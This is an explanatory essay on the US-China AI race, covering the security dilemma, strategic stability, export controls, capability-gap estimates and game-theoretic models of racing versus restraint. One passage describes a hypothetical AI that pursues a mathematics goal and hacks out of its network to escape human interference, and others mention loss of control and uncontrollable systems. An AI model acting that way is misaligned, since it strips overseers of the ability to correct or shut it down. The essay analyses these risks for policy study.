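# The AI race between great powers: does racing make the world less stable?

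## What an AI race between states is, and what stability means

The United States and China both want to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and each government worries about what the other could do with a lead. In an AI race between states, each state speeds up AI development because it fears the other will build the most capable AI first. That fear creates racing pressure, which is the push to go faster or spend less on safety because of a rival's expected progress.

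On this definition, fear matters more than spending. Two countries that spend heavily on AI to improve their hospitals are not racing, however large their budgets. A race also requires both countries to take part, and it is unclear whether China intends to. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, is a volume of essays that the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, commissioned with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller raises the possibility that Chinese leaders would let the Americans pioneer the technology and then try to make better use of it. Governments also do not run most of the laboratories. Companies do much of the most advanced work, and Sarah Kreps, another political scientist in the volume, points out that their timetables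 and incentives can differ from those of the states they are based in.

### Why many scholars avoid the phrase "arms race"

Politicians and journalists often call this competition an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that scholars tend to reject the label for the competition as a whole. An arms race is a contest over weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, grouped it with electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the US Department of Defense's spending, and that the real contest is over which military can absorb the technology.

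Other critics object to the word "race" as well. Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, has published the argument that there is no finish line. New weapons have always spread to other countries with the means to build them, and software is easier to copy than hardware, so a temporary lead brings little advantage. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* asks how anyone would measure who is ahead, and adds that people who announce an arms race are usually pressing for more spending or attacking whoever is in office. The label was still in dispute in the summer of 2026, when Cambridge University's Bennett School published an anthology against it, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*.

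These are good reasons to choose words carefully, but they don't settle whether the competition is a race. The scholars in Hatz's review accept that an arms race in military uses of AI could take place within the wider competition. The prediction that the competition will have no finish line is also disputed, because some people expect one country's lead in AI to become permanent.

### What the competitors hope for and fear

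Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Experts define these terms differently. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe tie AGI to economically valuable work, while Mueller also requires that the system be able to improve itself, an ability on which many forecasts of explosive growth depend. James Fearon, a political scientist who is sceptical of the grander claims, calls the usual description of superintelligence "more of a placeholder than a definition". Governments that disagree about where the threshold lies will have trouble judging how close a rival is to it.

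The largest prize would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, and keep doing so. A better fighter jet does not qualify, and neither does a two-year head start that everyone else then makes up. Mueller lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide, any of which might contribute to such an advantage:

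- military and cyber power against which other states have no defence
- protection good enough to stop a large nuclear strike
- economic growth fast enough to redraw the world's distribution of power
- tools for manipulating a rival's politics from outside

Whether AI could really do any of this is a separate matter. Governments may act on the expectation well before anybody knows.

The competitors also have reason to fear losing control of their own AI systems, meaning that humans can no longer correct them or shut them down. Winning the race does not protect against this. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage describes how it might happen even if no one designed the system to do harm. In his example, a system with a harmless-sounding goal, such as advancing mathematics, hacks its way out of its computer network because human interference would get in the way of that goal.

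### Deterrence and two kinds of attack

Nuclear weapons shape how great powers compete. Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making it seem unlikely to succeed or likely to bring unacceptable harm to the attacker. Between nuclear powers, it rests mainly on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines that its enemy cannot find could still retaliate if a surprise attack destroyed all its airfields and silos. A rival seeking a decisive strategic advantage over such a country would need a way to neutralise its retaliation.

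When deterrence fails, the attack may be preemptive or preventive, depending on the attacker's reasons. A state attacks preemptively because it believes the enemy is about to strike. It attacks preventively because it expects to be weaker later, and the enemy may have no plans to strike. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually is not. Writers on AI often blur the two. Brundage, for example, uses "preemptive war" for an attack meant to stop a rival from acquiring some future AI capability, which is preventive under the definitions above.

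### The security dilemma

Fear of this kind can grow between states that would both prefer to be left alone. In the classic account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis observed that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid German coasts and cut Germany off from its colonies, whatever the British intended.

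The problem extends beyond weapons. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that if both Britain and Russia built one, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. On balance, then, it was better to build. The author never considered that neither side might build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. Railways are a general-purpose technology, which is one reason not to be much reassured that AI is not a weapon.

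Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether outsiders can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one, and whether attack or defence has the advantage. A state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours if it can buy equipment that is clearly only for defence. If defence is also easier than attack, no state needs to hurry. Jervis describes the opposite case, in which attack has the advantage and peaceful states acquire the same arms as aggressors, as "doubly dangerous".

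AI does poorly on the first condition because progress is hard to count. During the Cold War each superpower could count the other's missiles, but Kreps describes AI progress as sitting in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Brundage is somewhat more hopeful, since training the most capable systems takes huge data centres and chips from a handful of suppliers, and outsiders can estimate how many chips a country has. But they can't tell from a chip count what the owner is doing with the chips or how good its algorithms are.

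The second reason is that civilian and military uses of AI look alike. Software that plans a company's supply chain can coordinate a swarm of attack drones, and drones that monitor crops can scout a battlefield with small adjustments. Vaynman and Volpe say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. To check that a system is peaceful, an inspector would have to see its algorithms and data, which are economic and military secrets that a state must keep from its rivals.

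There is no agreed answer on whether AI favours attack or defence. Fearon guesses that it would favour the defender in a conventional land war, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. Even if he is right, this may not make war less likely, because states act on what they believe about who has the advantage. Before 1914, most European leaders thought that attack had the advantage. Jervis recounts that this belief pushed each side to move first, before trenches and machine guns proved it wrong.

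### Two meanings of stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no state gains by striking first. The phrase covers two quite different situations.

The economist Thomas Schelling called a crisis stable when neither side sees a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. Vulnerable weapons undermine this kind of stability. If each side's missiles can destroy the other's on the ground, the side that waits may lose its forces, and both sides know it. According to Jervis, the superpowers replaced their most exposed bombers and missiles partly because they came to understand this danger better. A government whose forces can survive an attack can wait to see what the other side does.

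Stability can also fail without a crisis. A government that expects to be far weaker than its rival in ten years may wonder whether war now would be better than whatever the rival could force on it then. Stability in this longer-term sense means that no state gains by attacking now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, mocked preventive war as suicide from fear of death, but Jervis also quotes him as saying that no government that thought war inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy choose the moment.

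A pair of states can be stable in one sense and unstable in the other. For example, if two nuclear powers have well-hidden submarines, neither can disarm the other this year, so a crisis gives neither a reason to rush. But if one is a few years away from an AI system that the other believes will be able to find submarines, the lagging state has a motive to attack soon, even though the current military balance hasn't changed. Building more submarines of the same kind may do little to remove that motive. Conversely, two countries with exposed missiles have a great deal to fear from a crisis, but little to fear from the coming decade if there is no prospect of change.

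In both situations, leaders act on what they believe. Mueller argues that the actual pace of progress towards AGI matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers expect of it. A government might go to war to stop a rival from building an AI that could disarm it, even if such an AI were technically impossible.

### Three catastrophic moves

A catastrophic move is an irreversible act that puts whole states or humanity at risk. An AI race between nuclear powers could lead to three of them:

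1. The leader uses its AI to disarm or dominate its rivals.
2. A state that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme, and the fighting grows into a major war.
3. A competitor releases an AI system that nobody can control.

Releasing an uncontrollable system requires no hostile intent. Two governments could have no reason whatever to attack one another and still do it, each through its own carelessness, so strategic stability is not the same thing as safety. (Other dangers exist. Brundage also worries about terrorists with AI-designed pathogens, and about a "flash war" in which automated systems on both sides escalate faster than humans can step in.)

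The same change in a race may make one catastrophic move more likely and another less likely. If two rivals stay close together, perhaps neither gets far enough ahead to disarm the other, but both may feel that they have no time for careful testing. A long lead would give the leader time to test, but might also give the laggard a stronger reason to attack. A faster race might shorten the period in which an attack on the leader's programme makes sense, but also leave less time to learn whether the finished system is controllable. Some proposals openly accept such a trade-off. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that Hatz traces to the logic of the nuclear stand-off, rivals would threaten to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence. They would thus rely on the threat of attacking an AI programme to prevent its owner from dominating the others.

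The claim that "racing is destabilising" is incomplete until someone specifies which move becomes more likely, and compared with what alternative. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Kreps and Brundage disagree about where the main danger lies. Kreps sees it in the long uncertain period before advanced AI arrives, when governments can misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions, while Brundage sees it in the unrestrained competition itself. The volume's editors expect the answer to depend on whether competitive pressure does the harm Brundage predicts, and on whether it makes rivals less willing to let each other see what they are building.

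## How rivalry between states speeds up AI development

A government that fears coming second in AI can spend public money on computing, or make it easier for its companies to spend theirs. It can speed up permits for data centres and power plants, and hold back rules that would slow its developers. It can also try to slow its rival by refusing to sell it chips. Each of these steps raises the rival's own fear of coming second, a pattern known as the security dilemma.

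Rivalry between states might not speed up AI development. Companies might build just as fast without a foreign rival, the rival might not respond, or a government might talk about a race while doing little to win it.

### The American side

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that China could compete for it once its leaders recognized the importance of AGI. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as a sign that Americans had come to believe a race was under way.

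The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*, but it relied on private companies. The government would remove rules it considered unnecessary and speed up permits for data centres and their power supply. Most of the investment was private. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would invest about $764 billion in AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

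Fear of China had its most visible effect in September 2026, when it became the main argument against slowing AI development. A researcher at Anthropic, a leading American AI company, had issued a dire public warning, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace. Some Democrats asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess so that Congress could pass safeguards. As CBS News reported in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Johnson replied that rushing rules into law would mean the country "will lose the race to China". President Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" that made only China happy, and added: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

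Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, said that week, "You cannot do safety from second place," according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*. But Johnson's claim is open to doubt. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt.

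The administration has also restricted its own country's AI companies. In June 2026 it banned non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching the model off for everyone, the Hindustan Times reported in *China is having another AI moment*. Over the summer, parts of the administration came to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models.

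### Slowing the other side down

Export controls do not directly speed up AI development in the country that imposes them. The United States restricts sales to China of its best AI chips and the machines needed to make such chips, to keep China behind. Anthropic argued in 2026 that closing loopholes in the controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

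In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, export its H200 to China, which suggests that the US government does not put winning the race above every other goal. According to an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, three million of these chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An article for Brookings, a Washington think tank, defended the decision, arguing that superintelligence was not imminent, so strict controls would deprive American suppliers of their largest foreign market for little gain. Its evidence was that AI progress had levelled off, which now looks wrong.

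By November 2026, however, Washington had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*) cites a Reuters report that the leading Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had delayed releases because it lacked chips. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, was adapting its software to run on Huawei chips.

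American controls on AI chips probably made China's effort to produce its own chips more urgent. This is the clearest case of one country's measures prompting the other to act. The China specialist Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China was aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The effort began before the controls. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan that Beijing published in 2015, called for more home-made chips seven years before the first broad American controls.

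### The Chinese side

In 2017 the Chinese government set out a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to Chan, though, China's policymakers and most of its industry are running "several different AI races", for cheaper and more efficient models, for wide adoption, and for AI in physical machines. Chan attributes this partly to government priorities and partly to a shortage of chips and capital.

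China's leaders also speak openly about the risk of losing control of AI. Xi Jinping warned of it in June 2026, and said a month later that countries must work together to keep AI under human control. In September, the country's spy chief wrote that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party rule. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that this accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government.

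Even so, Beijing refuses to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that it regards the idea as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". American proposals make that reading easy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, paired the call for a slower pace with a call to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". From Beijing this must look like an invitation to stay behind. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thinks it would be "a huge leap" to conclude from China's warnings that it wants a negotiated solution, particularly while it believes itself at a disadvantage. (The two governments did agree in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to VOA.)

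Chinese companies sound more like American ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, Chan notes. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that Chinese developers, like OpenAI and Anthropic, have said their own models are speeding up their research. Such statements worry rivals because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. If each generation sped up the development of the next, whoever mastered the process might pull ahead too fast for anyone to catch up. However, the speedups these developers describe are still far from a model improving itself without engineers.

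### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues think China is probably not racing the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public words or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to win such a race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, who concludes that the story of this race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

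The way Chinese companies release their models supports this view. Many of the best are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights eleven days later. A government that expected one of these systems to give it a decisive strategic advantage would hardly let the developer publish the weights.

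The main evidence on the other side is alleged copying. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of large-scale "distillation", training a model on the outputs of a better one to reproduce its abilities. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) describes the accusation, which several leading Chinese companies reject. American officials take the copying to mean that China ultimately wants the same capabilities, whatever its diplomats say about adoption.

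If the accusation is true, it shows that Chinese companies want models as good as the American ones, as any competitor would, but not that their government has a plan to reach superintelligence first. The case that China is not racing also has a weakness, because a government short of chips would concentrate on efficiency and adoption whether it had decided against a race to superintelligence or lacked the chips for one. China's present behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what it would do with ten times the computing power.

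### Companies or governments?

Competition between companies within each country would produce much of the speed even without rivalry between states. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in its listing *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's most immediate competitors are American. In China, Zhipu's scores on public tests directly affect its share price, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, and its home market has more than 1,100 large language models and a fierce price war. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China.

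Rivalry between states does more to prevent a slowdown in AI development than to speed it up. In September 2026 the heads of two leading American companies asked for a slower pace, and politicians refused, citing the need to beat China. No commercial motive explains that refusal as directly. Governments also fund things that the market would supply more slowly, such as China's chip industry, but American export controls slow Chinese developers down. The net effect on the global pace is hard to work out, and nobody has a good estimate of how much of that pace is due to states.

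Commercial interest and national fear also reinforce each other. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying about China comes from the technology industry, which knows more about AI than the government does and gains from policies that favour competition. Some of these lobbyists may believe that China is a threat, while others may be exaggerating the threat.

### How far ahead is the United States?

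The size of the American lead matters for policy because Amodei and others treat it as the limit on how much the United States can slow down without falling behind. In the newest official estimate of overall ability, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's model in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in fields from mathematics to cybersecurity. It then used a statistical method from school testing to score each model's ability and each task's difficulty on the same scale. A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a better chance when its ability is higher. After rescaling, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times the odds of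 solving a given task.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 on mathematics contests, but on a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 per cent. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment likewise found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Chinese developers seem to be tuning their models to the public tests, possibly without meaning to. CAISI may have political reasons to find a large gap, as The Decoder warns, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14.

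Later figures vary a good deal:

- In July 2026 Kimi K3 did so well on public rankings that Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software break-in in 41 attempts, while the best American models managed it in 20 on average.
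- In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3 per cent on LiveBench, a public benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).
- In November Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.
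- In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The index had recently changed its method in a way that hurt Chinese models slightly.

Two countries' best models can score within 3 per cent of each other on a public test and still be eight months apart, because strong models all score near the top once a test becomes too easy for them. For late 2026, an estimated lag of four to nine months seems reasonable, and the lag is probably more than six months on tasks that developers could not prepare for. These comparisons cover only released models, so they are of little use in judging what companies in either country have not yet released.

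The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site. This compares only two sites. For chip production, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2026, and gets nearly three times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia's output is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times and the efficiency gap should grow to nine times, which would still leave Nvidia's output about 100 times Huawei's. The gap in the computing power that Chinese companies can use is smaller, because they have other sources, including Nvidia chips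 that they rent abroad.

China has more electricity to spare than the United States, but power is of limited use without chips. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, compared with 54 in the United States, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that it is. For this to happen, talk of a race would have to change American policy, and China would then have to respond by speeding up its own pursuit of superintelligence.

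There is decent evidence that talk of a race affects American policy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would let the country slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Qian argues that the fear of losing no longer depends on the measured gap, and that people sustain it by pointing to China's advantages in talent, data or electricity, most of which matter little at the frontier. If so, a bigger lead won't ease the fear. One could reply that a lead of a few months could easily be lost when progress is this fast, so it would be odd not to worry.

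There is less evidence on how China has responded. Its Foreign Ministry complains about "narratives of threat", but this does not show that China is racing. Some of the talk of a race also comes from China. In October 2026 the state newspaper China Daily ran *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which repeated the 3 per cent figure approvingly.

If American rhetoric and restrictions push China into racing, Chinese spending on the largest training runs should rise after them. But American alarm often follows a Chinese release, as it did with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, so both governments may be reacting to the same event. Changes in chip controls offer a cleaner comparison, because Washington loosened them in December 2025 and tightened them in 2026 while talk of a race remained prominent. If Chinese policy followed the controls, restrictions matter more than rhetoric. If it followed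 neither the controls nor the rhetoric, it probably reflects China's own aims.

Researchers could also watch for the signs that Rendall and colleagues say are missing. If Beijing told its companies to stop publishing their best models, or gathered their chips into a single secret project, that would be strong evidence of a race. To show that American talk had caused the change, researchers would still need to know what Chinese officials had said to one another beforehand.

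Qian's half of the argument is easier to test. An experimenter could tell some congressional staff that China is four months behind and others that it is 14, then ask both groups whether they would support a slowdown. If Qian is right, the two groups should give similar answers.

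## When racing is the rational choice

A government can believe that an AI race is dangerous, wish that nobody were racing, and still have good reason to race. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps to work out when it does. A game theorist lists each side's options, puts a number (a payoff) on how much each side values each outcome, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. A government is "rational" in this sense if it picks the option with the highest expected payoff for itself, though the payoffs may rest on foolish beliefs.

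Most of the argument is about which of two games the AI race resembles. In the prisoner's dilemma, which the RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. Each would rather hunt the stag, but only if the other does too.

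In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each side will break an agreement to slow down unless somebody enforces it. Each side in a trust dilemma wants to keep the agreement, provided it is confident enough that the other will.

### The RAND model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two identical countries. Each country chooses between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one without knowing the other's choice. The accelerated strategy is faster because it puts less into reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff of A. The other receives B, which reflects what it can gain by adopting AGI that the first country developed.

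If both countries choose the same strategy, each has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below 50 per cent. And if either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Country 1's expected payoffs are as follows, and country 2's mirror them:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
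|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country 1: accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose that country 2 stays at baseline. By accelerating, country 1 raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. It therefore accelerates if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If country 2 accelerates instead, c doesn't affect country 1's decision, because both countries will bear it either way. Country 1 then accelerates to get back to an even chance. So when the inequality holds, the countries face the prisoner's dilemma of the title. Each accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, and each ends up worse off by c than if neither had accelerated.

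When c is larger than the gain from accelerating alone, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. For example, if the first prize is 10, the second is 4 and a lone accelerator wins 80 per cent of the time, the threshold is c = 1.8. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China could cooperate if they agreed that the risks exceed the advantage of coming first and each could check what the other was doing.

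In this model, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c becomes. Even if c stood for near-certain extinction, a country with an accelerating rival would do better to accelerate too. This odd result arises because the model subtracts c in full from both countries' payoffs whenever either one accelerates, even if the careful country wins the race with a safer AI.

### Racing over many rounds

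Governments can change course as they learn more, so Abraham and colleagues also model a game with an indefinite number of rounds, in which the countries choose again each round. With probability p, AGI does not arrive in a given round, and the countries collect the returns on ordinary AI progress. Each country gets C if both stay at baseline and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and the game ends with the payoffs in the table.

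If each country has to pick one strategy and keep it until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

The left side is the net gain from accelerating alone, which counts for less the longer AGI is likely to take. The right side is how much more a country earns in the meantime when both countries hold back than when it accelerates alone. Where the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, restraint therefore requires C to be greater than F. This condition is hard to meet, because a country that accelerates alone would presumably earn more from its better models.

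Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can punish each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both stay at baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Rearranged, the condition for restraint becomes

c + (p / (1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by setting off a permanent race, and the right side is what it gains by moving first. As p approaches 1, the term containing C − D grows without limit, so restraint will hold if countries do better under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration while everyone waits.

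Some invented numbers show how much the expected date of AGI matters. Keep the prizes and odds above, set c at 1, and let C be 1, D be 0.8 and F be 1.5. In a single round these countries would race. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 2.8 and the right side about 0.8, so restraint holds comfortably. If the chance is 50 per cent, the figures are 1.2 and 1.25, and restraint just fails. Two rivals could thus keep an agreement while AGI seems distant and lose it when AGI seems close, with no change in how they feel about the risk. (The RAND model keeps p fixed, so strictly this compares two different worlds.)

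### A worked example

The example below uses hypothetical numbers. It keeps the prizes of 10 and 4 and the lone accelerator's 80 per cent chance of winning, but both countries now lose H only if the AI that arrives first came from an accelerated programme. H is an expected loss, so a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that a country values at −50 gives an H of 5.

| A country's own choice | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
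|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7 | 5.2 − 0.8H |
| Accelerate | 8.8 − 0.8H | 7 − H |

The 8.8 is an 80 per cent chance of 10 plus a 20 per cent chance of 4. Three ranges of H lead to three different games:

- **Below 2.25, both countries race, although both lose by it.** If H is 2, accelerating pays 7.2 against a cautious rival, where restraint pays 7. Against a racing rival it pays 5, where restraint pays 3.6. Both accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 7.
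- **Between 2.25 and 9, each country races only if it expects the other to.** If H is 5, accelerating against a cautious rival pays only 4.8, so neither wants to start. But a country whose rival is already accelerating gets 2 by joining in and 1.2 by holding back.
- **Above 9, neither country races.** If H is 10, holding back against a racing rival pays −2.8, and joining in pays −3.

Racing stops above 9 because a country that holds back still has a one in five chance of building a safe AI first. If the harm is large enough, protecting that chance is worth more than improving the odds of winning.

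In the middle range, how confident a country needs to be that its rival will hold back also depends on H. If H is 3, a country should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 67 per cent chance that its rival will too. If H is 5, a 27 per cent chance is enough.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Those who see a prisoner's dilemma either set H low or leave it out. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each state a payoff equal to its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone loses by definition. The paper ranks relative power above safety on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a more distant one. Some officials may well think this way. But fear of catastrophe restrains no state in this model because the payoffs don't include one.

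Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue for a much higher H by starting from the racers' own premises. Their target is the argument that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them:

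- A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before its completion.
- An AI able to overpower the world's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. To win such an advantage before others caught up, its abilities would have to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.
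- The few people in charge of the AI would have as much power over their own country as over foreign ones, and a coup would become much easier.

These dangers would not arise if superintelligence were less powerful or arrived more gradually, but states would then have less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only because it expected the other to.

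Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own, so the United States goes ahead. If inspections could reduce the 20 per cent to 5, it would hold back. They therefore think verification could make cooperation possible even if it were far from perfect.

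How good inspections must be to reassure a government about its rival depends on how dangerous it thinks its own project is. A government that saw only a 1 per cent chance of losing control would need inspections good enough to bring the chance of Chinese cheating below 1 per cent. If it were more confident in its own engineers, it would need even better inspections.

The trust dilemma also depends on what governments want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek survival, not supremacy. A state that valued supremacy for its own sake would value winning the race more, which could turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Their third danger, the concentration of power, is a weaker reason for restraint than the other two, because a ruler who expects to control the superintelligence may not regard that concentration as a loss.

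*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be before building superintelligence alone stops being attractive. In its model, nothing changes if both sides pause, while a side that builds alone either wins or causes a disaster that ruins everyone. If the disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. It falls to 10 per cent if the disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that leaders might value winning enormously, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

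How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect these thresholds, because a state that is sure its rival has paused can't lose and weighs only victory against disaster. In the RAND model, AGI arrives whatever the countries do and one of them always comes second, so the difference in value between coming first and second matters a lot. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "restraint" means. A fairly small risk of catastrophe can make restraint stable if it means that nobody builds AGI, but if it means that both countries continue more carefully, each is still tempted to get ahead.

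A race doesn't show which of the two readings is right, since mistrustful rivals would race in either game. The readings differ in what a government would do if it were sure the other had stopped. The little evidence from Washington points towards the prisoner's dilemma, since the people Qian questioned favoured policies that treat a larger lead as always better. But no American government has faced a verified Chinese halt, and officials might answer differently if they did.

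### Would states race towards a likely catastrophe?

Tan (2025) is much gloomier than either reading, claiming in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that states will race however large the potential catastrophe. In an article for general readers at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan notes that nobody in a normal market builds a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding. Tan argues that states will build AI anyway, because the winner alone gets the prize while everyone shares the risk of extinction.

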